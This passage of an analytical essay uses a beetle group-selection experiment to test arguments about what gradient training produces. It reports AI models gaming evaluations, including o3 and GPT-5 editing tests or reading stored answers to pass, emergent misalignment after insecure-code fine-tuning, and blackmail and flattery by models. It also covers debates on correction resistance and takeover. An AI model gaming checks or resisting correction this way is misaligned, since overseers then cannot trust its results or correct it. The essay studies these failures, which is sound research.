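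In the quail experiment, Muir and colleagues selected two sets of birds for weight at 43 days and treated them alike except for their housing. One set shared cages with half-siblings, the other with birds from different fathers. Over 17 rounds of selection, weight rose by 1.30 grams per round in the birds housed with relatives and by 0.13 grams in the others. Deaths were also lower among the birds housed with relatives, at 6.6% compared with 8.5%. The tenfold difference in weight gain came from the housing. In a family cage, a bird whose genes made it aggressive tended to have aggressive cage-mates, and the damage they did lowered its estimated value to the breeder.

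The responses did not differ significantly from the theory's predictions. Muir and colleagues could calculate these predictions only after measuring how quail affect each other's weight, so the agreement is evidence for the theory, not evidence that anyone could have guessed the outcome in advance. Wilson writes that laboratory group selection worked so well that it surprised even its supporters. They had mostly modelled single genes for selfishness or altruism, and had not allowed for the many ways animals in a group affect one another.

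Another of Wilson's experiments shows that someone who knows the selection criterion may still be able to predict little about the means. He and William Swenson grew plants in pots of sterilised soil, adding to each pot six grams of living soil from one well-mixed batch. They used soil from under the largest plants to start the next set of pots, and kept a separate line using soil from under the smallest. The two lines came to affect plant growth differently. A forecaster could have predicted that one line would grow larger plants than the other, but with hundreds of species of microbes in each gram, nobody could have said beforehand which of them would be responsible.

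Restraint of the kind the group selectionists meant can also evolve. Baer and colleagues give the example of a germ that multiplies so fast that it kills its host before infecting another. The fast strain wins inside each host, but a slower strain may infect more hosts. In 2006, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues reported an experiment on a similar conflict in viruses that attack bacteria. When the viruses could migrate only between neighbouring populations, they evolved to use up their hosts more slowly than when they could migrate anywhere.

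The virus experiment is closer to Wynne-Edwards's idea than Wade's experiment was, because the viruses persisted by not exhausting what they lived on. It does not support his claims about grouse or deer, which differ from viruses in almost every relevant respect. But it contradicts the idea that only a sentimental human would expect selection between groups to produce restraint. Viruses also can't eat their neighbours' offspring, which was the alternative that did so well in the beetles.

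### What is left of the search-order explanation

According to step 4, the biologists failed because of the way a human mind searches. Yudkowsky concedes in *Anthropomorphic Optimism* that evolution had no obvious search order in this case. The order of mutations also hardly matters for the beetles, because Wade's colonies responded within three or four generations. That is too fast to depend much on new mutations, so selection must have acted mostly on genetic differences the beetles already had.

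Suppose that ordinary beetles in a large colony leave 10 surviving offspring each, cannibals leave 11 and restrained breeders leave 9. If cannibals and restrained breeders each start as 1% of the colony, then after ten generations cannibals make up 2.6% and restrained breeders 0.35%. Both variants were present from the start and nothing searched for either, so the difference in offspring alone makes cannibals more than seven times as common as restrained breeders.

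However, the solutions people consider differ from the variants selection has to work with. Yudkowsky's tribe can agree on one child per couple and punish couples who break the agreement. Beetles cannot make agreements, so the human solution has no close equivalent among the variants in a beetle colony. A person who proposes restraint for beetles may be picturing such an agreement and forgetting that each beetle would have to restrain itself unilaterally. This mistake is anthropomorphic because it credits animals with a human way of cooperating, but it doesn't depend on finding cannibalism repellent.

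The way Wade measured his colonies also meant that a count could be low for many reasons. In the comments under *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, one reader asked whether Wade had selected for few young rather than few adults. Another replied that selecting for few young would have forced some kind of restricted breeding, while a count of adults could fall in several ways. That is not quite right, because eating eggs would also lower a count of the young. But the later in life an experimenter counts the animals, the more things can reduce their number before the count.

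Yudkowsky's best reply is that only specialists have this knowledge. Park and his students had spent years watching flour beetles, and Muir could measure what one quail does to another. People who ask what an unfamiliar optimizer will produce often have no such experience and have to rely on intuition. They probably would think of smaller families before they thought of beetles eating other beetles' young. A trained biologist could have predicted the cannibalism, but that doesn't help someone without the training, and the biologist may do no better when the optimizer is new to everyone.

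The reply is right about people who rely on intuition, but it changes what the beetles are evidence of. A novice who doesn't know how beetles develop will probably overlook slow growth and low body weight as well as cannibalism. Ignorance of the species would explain all three omissions, whereas Yudkowsky's explanation covers only the cannibalism, since nobody finds slow growth repellent. His explanation would gain support if novices readily thought of slow growth and low body weight but still missed cannibalism.

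The two explanations also suggest different remedies. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky says that people whose preferences have suggested an answer may need to clear their minds and start over. That would help a biologist who knew the beetles but had let his hopes decide the matter, but not a novice, who could be neutral and still not know that larvae eat eggs. In the comments under the 2008 essay, a reader who found its argument terrifying asked how humans could overcome the problem. Yudkowsky answered that "somehow, bridges stay up", and that one should look for mathematics that gives precise predictions. Griffing's theory is such mathematics, but Muir and colleagues could use it only after they had measured how the birds affected one another.

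## Which steps of the argument carry over to gradient training

A developer who trains a neural network knows the exact selection criterion, a score written as a formula, and a program calculates how each parameter affects that score. But the developer usually has little idea how the finished network arrives at its answers. In step 5 of his argument, Yudkowsky claims that human expectations are no guide to what such a process will produce. How far the beetle experiment supports this claim depends on what Wade's selection and gradient training have in common.

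### The two processes part by part

Wade's experiment falls between natural selection and gradient training, because he chose which colonies to breed from but did not interfere with the beetles inside each colony.

| | Natural selection in the wild | Wade's colonies | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | An animal's surviving offspring | The colony's adults on day 37, and each beetle's offspring within the colony | The score of the network's outputs on the training examples |
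| What varies | Genes, among many animals | Genes, among beetles and among colonies | The parameters, usually of a single network |
| How the next version arises | Some animals leave more offspring, and mutation and the reshuffling of genes add variety | Wade founds new colonies from the ones he prefers | A program shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that improves the score |
| Who sets the criterion | Nobody | Wade between colonies, nobody within them | The developers |
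| When people can inspect and correct | Rarely or never | Every 37 days | After any step, and they can return to a saved copy |

The two processes share some mathematics. Price's equation gives the change in a trait's average as Cov(w, x) divided by the average of w. If each extra unit of the trait x adds s offspring, Cov(w, x) equals s × Var(x), so

change in trait = (Var(x) / average w) × s

In the simplest kind of gradient training,

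change in parameter = learning rate × slope of the score

where the learning rate is a small number that the developer chooses. Both equations multiply a slope, which measures how much a small change would help, by a step size. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) extends the comparison to most learning algorithms with the formula Δθ = Mf + b + ξ. Here f is the push towards better performance, M sets how far the system moves in response, b covers other systematic influences such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is noise.

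Even random trial and error follows the gradient on average. Suppose a program copies a network with a tiny random change ε in each parameter, and the copy replaces the original with probability ½ + k × (gain in score). For tiny changes, the gain is the sum over all parameters of ε times the slope of the score with respect to that parameter. If the changes are independent, average zero and have variance σ², each parameter moves on average by kσ² times its slope. This assumes that the scoring criterion stays fixed, but in nature it often changes. For example, how much a beetle gains by eating eggs depends on how many eggs the others lay.

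So Yudkowsky can fairly call both processes optimizers, but the step sizes in the two equations come from different places. In natural selection, the step depends on Var(x), the variation that already exists. Baer's fish probably failed to respond because they lacked the right inherited differences. Gradient training doesn't need this variation, because the program calculates the effect of changes that no existing network has. It is also far more efficient. Testing a billion parameters one at a time would take a billion trial runs, while a single gradient calculation provides the same information with only a few times the computation of one run.

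Neither natural selection nor a gradient calculation responds directly to human wishes. In the text on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky points out that evolution has no component that could respond to an argument about what it ought to do, and the same is true of a gradient calculation. People's wishes do affect training when developers choose the examples and the score, and when they change the score because they dislike a result. Wade could likewise have changed the criterion he used to select beetles, but no one can revise the selection criterion for wild foxes.

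### Competition inside the group

The group selectionists overlooked that animals that show restraint lose out to others in their own group. That mistake has no clear counterpart when developers train one network on one score. The training program adjusts each parameter according to its effect on the whole network's score. Parameters do not breed, and none can become more common at the expense of its neighbours.

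Gradient training is like selection among groups whose members are all identical. F_ST is then 1, so the condition C/B < F_ST holds, and a trait spreads, whenever its benefit to the whole (B) exceeds its cost (C). Someone who expects training to favour whatever raises the network's score is therefore reasoning much as the group selectionists did, but here the reasoning is roughly sound. It can still fail if small steps never lead to the better solution.

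The difference between individual and group selection can have a counterpart when developers train several agents together. Suppose five agents share a simulated warehouse, and one of them could learn to block the aisles, which adds 2 to its own output and takes 1 from each of the other four. If the developers score each agent on its own output, training strengthens the habit. If they score the team's total output, training weakens it, because blocking lowers the total by 2. Muir's hens showed the same difference when he switched from selecting the best individual layers to selecting the best cages.

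Competition would matter more if AI systems could reproduce on their own. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems because they vary, differ in success and pass on their features, and that it will tend to make them selfish. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet the same three conditions, yet breeders have made many dogs gentle. They think what matters is who controls reproduction. At present people decide which AI systems to build, copy and discard. If systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money, they would "go feral", and a system that took only a modest share would leave fewer copies than a greedy one. They agree with Hendrycks that this would be a grave danger. They also warn that human control does not guarantee safety, since an army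 could deliberately select the most lethal systems.

By their test, Wade's beetles were only partly domesticated, because nobody controlled breeding inside a colony. The experiment is therefore closer to a population of AI agents whose owners look only at the group's total than to a single network learning from one score.

### Evolution as evidence about AI

Yudkowsky's argument does not require gradient training to resemble natural selection. On Read the Sequences, he says people have "no license to expect" that their brains will predict a process whose causal structure is very different from a human brain's. The beetles can then serve as a counterexample to the rule that any sensible optimizer would do what a person would do, and one counterexample is enough to refute a universal rule even if beetles have little in common with computers.

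But the counterexample doesn't show what training will produce instead. Using the beetles' cannibalism to predict AI behavior would require selection and gradient training to be alike in the relevant ways. Yudkowsky stresses that brains are unlike other optimizers, but beetles and networks are also unlike each other. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) later made a similar point in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They caution against general biological analogies because gradient descent is so different from natural selection, but allow that specific, narrow ones can be useful.

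They consider the most important difference to be how much each process can store. The information natural selection has accumulated about building a human has to fit in a genome of about 750 megabytes. Gradient training sets every parameter directly. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model they mention, has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times the size of the genome.

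Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes genuinely friendly AI less likely. A genome has no room for a complete guide to lying, so evolution made people seem honest by making them actually care about honesty, which took less genetic information. A network can store a vast number of conversational patterns, so the shortcut is less necessary. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, start from the same difference and reach the opposite conclusion. Genes contain nothing that an animal learns during its life, so evolution influences behaviour only coarsely, whereas training adjusts the connections that produce behaviour. Behaviour should therefore follow the training data closely. They compare training to upbringing, since a child raised in a culture where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too.

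Both sides may be partly right. Finer control does help developers match a network's outputs to the examples. It is weaker evidence of how the network will behave in situations the examples do not cover, because a network with more capacity can match the same examples in more ways. The comparison with a child also assumes some of what Barnett and his co-authors want to show, because the child, like its teachers, has a brain that evolved for learning from other people.

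Pope (2023) raises a further objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which criticises the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead while safety methods stop working, as human abilities leapt ahead of biological evolution. Two processes were at work in humans, since evolution shaped brains and the brains then did their own learning. Pope estimates that a brain, at two updates a second, makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Death then erases most of what the brain learned, except for what culture passes on. Developers do not train AI systems this way, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same leap.

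Pope applies the same reasoning to people's use of contraception, although evolution selected them for reproduction. Others treat this as an example of a system that behaves well in training and badly afterwards. He replies that each generation grows up and learns afresh, so ancestral and modern brains come from two different training runs rather than being the same trained system in a new setting.

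Writers who compare evolution with gradient training disagree about which processes correspond. Steven Byrnes, in an answer to *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, holds that evolution mostly designs the algorithm by which an animal learns during its life. That would make gradient training more like the animal's learning than like evolution. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, instead compares gradient training to evolution, and human learning to what a model learns from its input text after training.

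This dispute mostly doesn't apply to the beetle story, because beetles seem to inherit much of their tendency towards cannibalism rather than learn it. Pope's more general standard does apply to it. He says we should not cite an evolutionary result at all if we understand the mechanism behind it and AI training lacks that mechanism. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases.

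Wade's result partly passes Pope's test. He selected colonies for low numbers regardless of how they lost their young, and a training score can likewise reward a result regardless of how the network achieves it. But cannibals could also gain at the expense of other beetles in their colony, and a single network has no equivalent of this competition. Anyone who can identify the shared part of the mechanism has little need for the beetle example, because they can examine the training score directly and ask how else a network might satisfy it.

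### Breeders and their criteria

Some critics of the comparison with wild evolution prefer to compare training with selective breeding. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that breeders, like AI developers, choose both the selection criterion and the environment. Dogs became attached to humans because people selected them for it. The essay argues that gradient training should work even better, because it does not depend on lucky mutations and because a network, unlike a dog's genome, can represent an idea such as "what people want from a companion". The essay concedes that a network may understand such an idea without acting on it, and that an extremely intelligent dog might prefer to replace humans with better owners.

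Wade's beetles and Muir's hens were also selectively bred, so the beetle story is more relevant if training is compared to selective breeding than if it is compared to wild evolution. The breeding comparison also makes the successes relevant, such as Muir's peaceful hens and the decline of cannibalism in Wade's high-number colonies.

In *The Standard Analogy* (Davis 2024), two invented characters argue about these cases. Doomimir, the pessimist, cites the cannibal insects and the aggressive hens as proof that selecting for something does not reliably produce it. Simplicia, the optimist, accepts both examples but says they surprise only a breeder "who hasn't thought carefully about what selection pressures they're applying". This is close to Yudkowsky's own advice in 2007 to start from the selection criterion. The two characters disagree about whether careful thought will be enough when the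 system is as complicated as an AI.

Simplicia's best argument is that developers can supply much more detailed feedback than evolution does. Wade's selection used one number per colony every 37 days. Among the four hypothetical colonies, counting the adults again on day 44 would have exposed the colony that only matured late, and counting the eaten eggs would have exposed the cannibals. A developer can score a network on billions of examples, and each one rules out some of the ways to do well by accident.

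More feedback does not help if all of it leaves out the same thing. Selecting beetles on a hundred counts of adults would still have favoured cannibals. Doomimir makes this point about AI when he says that systems seem well behaved because developers have optimized them to seem so. Someone who judges a million answers by how convincing they are can still reward convincing falsehoods.

### Learning from human text

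Language models differ from anything a breeder has worked with, because they begin by imitating people. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network learns to predict what comes next in a vast amount of mostly human writing. Its score improves when it gives a higher probability to the words a person actually wrote. In Davis's dialogue, Simplicia argues that such a model solves problems by copying the steps people would use.

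If she is right, step 5 is doubtful, because asking what a person would do is a good way to predict a system that learned from what people do. Asked how a tribe should cope with a famine, a model that imitates human writing will probably suggest having fewer children long before it suggests eating other families' children. Towards_Keeperhood, who otherwise applies the beetle lesson to gradient descent, also allows for this.

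Yudkowsky and Soares reply that predicting people does not require being like them. A model need not become drunk to predict what a drunk person will say. They compare the model to a creature that is shut in a box and has to predict the conversation of aliens from trillions of examples. This is a good reason to doubt that a model shares human feelings. It is a weaker objection to forecasting a model's solutions by asking what a person would propose, since an excellent imitator would propose the same thing, whatever happens inside it. Such forecasts become less reliable in situations unlike any that people have written about.

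Human-like behaviour is also not necessarily good. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which language models blackmailed someone, cheated on coding tasks, flattered users or praised Hitler, and attribute them to alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this is recognisably human behaviour. If so, the cases support the human-text argument but also limit how reassuring it is. People have written a great deal about cheating, and a model trained on that text can learn how it works. The forecaster who missed cannibalism because it was repellent could miss fraud for the same reason, even though fraud is human behaviour too.

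Pretraining is also only the first stage. When Simplicia credits it with making models human-like, Doomimir answers that after pretraining a model, developers "immediately subjected it to reinforcement learning". In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on the result, a solution no human would think of gets the same score as a familiar one with the same result.

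Simplicia's response is that this kind of training strengthens what the model already does sometimes, and that developers often penalise it for moving far from the original model. How much protection this gives depends on the strength of the penalty. In the standard version, the best the model can do is to give each answer a new probability

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a program scores answers to coding problems by the share of tests they pass. Honest solutions pass half the tests, perhaps because some tests are faulty. A trick that fools the testing program passes all of them, and the remaining answers pass none.

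| Kind of answer | Reward | After pretraining | Strong penalty (β = 0.5) | Weak penalty (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.5 | 30% | 52% | 17% |
| Trick | 1 | 1% | 5% | 83% |
| Useless | 0 | 69% | 44% | 0.3% |

The model mostly keeps its original preference for honest solutions when the penalty is strong, but the trick becomes more common than they are when the penalty is weak. If honest solutions had also passed every test, they would have stayed thirty times as common as the trick at any value of β. The habits a model learns from text therefore determine which solutions are more common among those that score equally well, but enough reinforcement can override these habits when the scores differ.

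The formula also leaves out how the model's starting habits affect what it tries. Training can reinforce a trick only after the model tries it, much as Wade could select only for differences his beetles already had. A trick that no human would think of may never come up. But training can approach it gradually if each small departure from human practice scores slightly higher than the last.

Simplicia says that a little reinforcement learning "for steering" doesn't seem dangerous when most of a model's ability comes from pretraining. Her argument weakens as reinforcement learning contributes more, and Yudkowsky and Soares observe that developers train current systems on artificial problems as well as on human text. A forecaster therefore needs to know how a system acquired a given ability. Human intuition should be more reliable about what a model learned from text than about what it learned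 by trial and error against a score.

### Forecasting from preference alone

The beetle story can support several conclusions about AI, some much stronger than others. The weakest is that nobody should predict what training will produce merely from what they would prefer. This requires just one premise, that a person's preferences affect training only through the examples, the score and later corrections. That premise follows from how gradient training works, so the beetles can illustrate it but add little evidence.

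Step 5 makes the stronger claim that human expectations are no guide at all. But people's preferences can be evidence about a process they control. Anyone who knows what dog breeders like can predict a good deal about dogs, and AI developers likewise keep adjusting their training until they like the results. Human expectations are also informative about models that learned from human text. The forecaster still has to ask whether the preference influenced the score or the data.

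### Expecting some unintended solutions

A stronger conclusion is that training will sometimes produce solutions its designers did not intend. This follows only if more than one solution can achieve the score, training can reach an unintended one, and that one scores at least about as well as the intended solution or is easier to reach.

In Wade's beetle experiment, a colony could have few adults for several reasons, selection could produce cannibalism, and cannibalism satisfied Wade's criterion. The experiment shows that the three premises can hold together in a real selection process. It does not show how often this happens in AI training, which we can learn only by studying trained systems.

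Counting possible outcomes can give a badly wrong estimate of the frequency. A colony can shrink in many ways and only one of them is restraint, so counting makes an unwelcome outcome seem likely. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) challenge this kind of reasoning by citing an experiment in which researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible additions of two numbers with up to four digits. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong. Anyone who counted functions would therefore expect the network to fail on new problems, but networks do generalise to them.

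Other researchers showed that bad solutions exist in practice by deliberately training networks that were almost perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Many of these networks lay close to ones that ordinary training finds. Yet in the case Belrose and Pope describe, ordinary training produced a network with 98.5% accuracy on new examples. Training does not choose among solutions at random, so counting the bad solutions was a poor way to predict the result.

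A defender of counting can answer that researchers worked for years to find methods that generalise well, so their success does not show that an unsolved problem will be solved without similar work. That is fair, but a count of possible solutions still has no predictive value until someone knows which ones a training method favours. Likewise, the useful evidence about the beetles was that a cannibal gets a meal while a beetle that limits its breeding gets nothing.

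### Expecting alien or hostile goals

The strongest conclusion is that training will give AI systems goals that are foreign to humans, or that lead them to act against humans. *Counting arguments in AI safety* sets out a common argument for it. A superintelligent AI could have any of a vast number of goals, only a tiny fraction of which are compatible with human survival. Unless there is good reason to think that training strongly favours that fraction, the AI will probably have a goal incompatible with our survival.

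This needs many more premises than expecting unintended solutions does. The system must have goals that persist in new situations, training must fail to favour safe ones, and people must fail to notice or correct the problem while they still can. Belrose and Pope dispute the first two. They reject the counting step and doubt that a network contains a separate goal that training could set wrongly. On their view, a goal is a way of describing patterns of behaviour, and the training data show which patterns to expect. Their example is a frog that snaps at flies. Nobody can say whether it aims at flies or at small black dots, and the answer makes no difference to feeding the frog.

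Putting the frog among black pellets would make a difference. Belrose and Pope say that training only has to produce the right behaviour in situations a system is likely to encounter. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much an AI's future situations will differ from those in its training.

Barnett and colleagues disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares on the premise about correction. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to make AI safe the way engineers made cars and aircraft safe, by releasing versions and fixing their faults. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this approach stops working once a system is strong enough to resist correction, so the methods must succeed the first time they face such a system. Barnett and colleagues doubt that a sharp boundary will separate such systems from earlier ones. They point out that nobody could easily shut down Microsoft, yet it cannot take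 over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range.

The beetle experiment supports none of the premises needed to argue that an AI would develop hostile goals. The cannibals met Wade's criterion, so they are not an example of a system that passes selection while aiming at something else. Nothing suggests that they had any goal concerning the size of the colony. They did not hide anything from Wade or resist him, and he could have changed his criterion at any count. Human contraception would be a more relevant example from evolution because it departs from what selection favoured, but Pope's objection applies most directly to that example.

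The claim that an AI will have alien goals and the claim that it will have hostile ones also need separate arguments. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues said that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. Even if learning from human text gave an AI thoroughly human motives, that would address only the worry that its motives will be alien.

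## What trained models show about unforeseen solutions

Tests of trained AI systems can show how often training produces solutions that nobody intended, which Wade's beetle experiment could not. Some also show what people expected beforehand. People can foresee a kind of failure without foreseeing any instance of it. A head teacher who pays staff according to their pupils' exam results can expect some cheating without knowing who will cheat, how, or how often. If people fail to foresee even the kind of failure, that supports step 5 of Yudkowsky's argument, because their expectations were no guide. People who miss only the instances may just know too little about the system, like a novice who doesn't know that beetle larvae eat eggs.

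### Early examples

An early computer simulation produced cannibals much as Wade's colonies did. In the 1990s Larry Yaeger built Polyworld, a simulated world whose creatures had small neural networks for brains and needed energy to survive and breed. In an early version, offspring were born with energy that their parents did not lose. Some creatures began staying in one place, mating, and eating their young. Yaeger had not planned this, but anyone who noticed that births created energy could have predicted it, since each newborn added food to the world.

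In 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described the general problem in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which lists reward hacking among five practical difficulties. One example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, and so might disable its own vision. The paper appeared years before anyone built the language models discussed below.

That same year, OpenAI trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the boat circled in a lagoon and hit the same few targets repeatedly. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, discusses this case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). The CoastRunners system had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game stood for, so it could not have known that it was not doing what was intended.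 METR argues that this explanation does not apply to recent language models.

### Language models that cheat on tests

METR gave OpenAI's model o3 tasks in programming and AI research, and a program scored the results. In some runs, o3 got a high score without doing the work. For example, it found the correct answer where the scoring program had stored it, or changed the scoring program so that any answer passed.

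METR had foreseen this kind of failure. Before using the tasks, it tested them on people and AI systems, partly to make them hard to cheat on. The loopholes o3 used were ones METR had missed.

The rate of cheating depended heavily on the task. METR detected it in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, but it was more than 43 times as common, at about 30%, on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring program there. Two careful testers using different tasks could therefore form opposite impressions of the same model. A tester who ran o3 a hundred times at the HCAST rate would have about an even chance of seeing no cheating, while ten runs at the RE-Bench rate would reveal it 97% of the time.

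After one such plan, METR also asked o3 ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, adding an instruction not to cheat made almost no difference, and most runs still contained a plan to cheat. When the prompt described the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts, although METR concedes that the scenario probably looked contrived.

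Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured the failure that others had foreseen. They altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. A task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. A program that follows the description fails such a test, so the share of tasks that a model passes is the share on which it cheated.

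When one test in each task was altered to expect a wrong answer, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from real software projects but only 2.9% of short programming puzzles. In a second version of the puzzles, which had tests that contradicted each other, changing the wording of the instructions could reduce GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%.

The loosest instructions were to follow the description and pass all the tests. No program could do both without cheating, so a model that passed the tests was arguably just choosing between conflicting instructions. But when Zhong and his co-authors removed the instruction to pass the tests, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85% of the puzzles. The strictest instructions were to stop and explain if the model found a faulty test. With these, GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33% of the puzzles. Wording mattered less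 on the software projects, where GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the contradictory tasks even with strict instructions.

Clear instructions reduced cheating, as most people would expect, but nobody could have predicted the size of the effect from the instructions alone. It was very large for GPT-5 on puzzles, moderate on larger projects, and close to zero for o3 on METR's task.

Changing the models' access to the tests had more predictable results, which one could have expected by asking what a high score depended on. When the experimenters hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero. When they let models read the tests but not edit them, cheating fell most for models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly cheated by editing.

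### One model, three measurements

METR's evaluation of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows how much trouble a foreseen failure can still cause. METR wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods. The estimate depended on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

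| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It used other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. METR had detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

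This happened ten years after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and one year after METR's own report on o3. METR knew to look for this kind of failure and had a definition ready. That let it recognise the problem but not avoid it, and it still could not estimate the model's capability to within a factor of twenty.

### How strange the exploits are

A schoolteacher would recognise most of these tricks as old ways to cheat, such as looking up the answers, altering the mark scheme or preparing only for the exact questions on the paper. Zhong and colleagues sorted the cheating on their contradictory software tasks into four types. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods, including redefining what it means for two values to be equal. Redefining equality is more ingenious, but a programmer who reads the code will understand it at once.

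The people who designed the tests considered cheating a possibility from the start, whereas the biologists in the beetle story did not think of the right answer. This is evidence against the idea that people cannot think of what an optimizer unlike a human will produce.

Human behaviour was nevertheless a poor guide to how often the models would cheat. METR paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for higher scores, but it knows of only one case in which a person cheated as the models do. People also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, but METR rarely saw this. A forecaster who asked what a person would do in the model's place would therefore have predicted honest work, while one who asked how a dishonest person might get the score would have predicted the methods quite well. The second question starts from the selection criterion, as Yudkowsky recommended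 in 2007, and human imagination was good enough to answer it.

The record may also make exploits look more familiar than they are, because it contains only the ones reviewers noticed. A trick no human would think of is presumably harder to spot than one every programmer knows. METR's two ways of finding suspicious runs each missed cases the other caught. Even with known types of cheating, the AI monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86–89% of cases on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the software projects. METR expects the problem to grow, since telling a clever solution from an illegitimate one already takes specialist knowledge on some tasks.

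### A result that experts did not expect

In at least one case, researchers missed a whole kind of failure. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported what they called *emergent misalignment*. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that ordinarily behaved well, a little further training, known as fine-tuning, on 6,000 examples. In each one, an apparent novice asked for help with a program, and the answer contained a security flaw without mentioning it. Training scored the model only on how closely it matched these answers.

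The model learned to write insecure code, but its behavior also changed outside programming. When a user said they were bored, it sometimes suggested taking a large number of sleeping pills. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes chose leading Nazis. It gave answers like these 6% of the time on a set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance, and 20% of the time on the eight questions they highlighted. The original model gave almost none.

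Evans told Filan (2025) in an interview that the team found this by accident while studying whether models can describe their own habits. A model trained on insecure code rated itself as poorly aligned with human interests, which made Betley curious enough to ask it unrelated questions. Evans at first suspected that the fine-tuning had simply broken the model.

Before publishing, the team surveyed AI and safety researchers, who in Evans's words "really did not predict this kind of thing." In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he called it "a little survey" and said the team had asked for predictions without revealing that the result was surprising. He also knew of no theory that had predicted the result. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by a team that later produced the effect with other training data, says the responses showed the effect to be "highly unexpected".

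The survey is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Evans describes the outcome without figures, so it is unclear how many people answered, or whether they thought the result impossible or just less likely than the alternatives. But the survey has a great advantage over the beetle story because the team collected the predictions before the forecasters knew the answer. Yudkowsky had to infer what the group selectionists would have said about cannibalism, and judging by the guppies, he seems to have been wrong.

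Whether anyone foresaw this kind of failure depends on how broadly one defines it. The survey respondents did not predict that training a model to do one harmful thing could make it harmful in unrelated ways. In comments published by the Science Media Centre in *“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI*, the Oxford researcher Paul Röttger made a broader claim, that it was not surprising that language models can behave in unintended and potentially dangerous ways. That is true, but almost any fault would fit that description, and he said it about a year after the discovery.

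### Why the experts were surprised

The survey does not show that the experts' preferences misled them, because experts also do badly at predicting results that nobody finds unpleasant. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested how well researchers in language processing could predict which of two research ideas would work better, using five specialists for each of five topics. The specialists' majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. Using only the best forecaster on each topic raised this to 60.0%, but that figure is inflated because the study picked those forecasters by their results on the same questions. An AI system built for the task reached 64.4%.

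Evans's own explanation of emergent misalignment also relies on a human analogy. A model trained on human writing has learned about many sorts of character. Someone who slips security flaws into a beginner's program is probably malicious in other ways too, so the simplest way for training to make such answers more likely may be to make the assistant's whole character more malicious. A forecaster who had asked what sort of person would write this code would have had a better chance of predicting the result. If Evans is right, the experts made too little use of human analogy, the opposite of the error the beetle story warns against. They may instead have thought of fine-tuning as a technical adjustment that affects one skill.

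According to Filan, Yudkowsky himself was among the safety researchers who regarded the result as very good news. On this view, if a little bad training moves a model towards evil in general, a little good training might move it towards good in general. Evans was more cautious. He pointed out that models often generalise strangely, and that a model might learn to be malicious only subtly, or only when nobody is watching. He also worried that nobody had noticed the effect until November 2024, although he thought researchers could have found it earlier.

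Researchers who had learned to expect emergent misalignment could still be wrong about when it would occur. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three versions of a model, fine-tuned separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of unrelated prompts, respectively. But as with Baer's fish, the result did not carry over reliably to other systems. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein, who found consistent misalignment in only two of 12 openly available models. The effect was concentrated in the largest models.

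### When the description of the task changes

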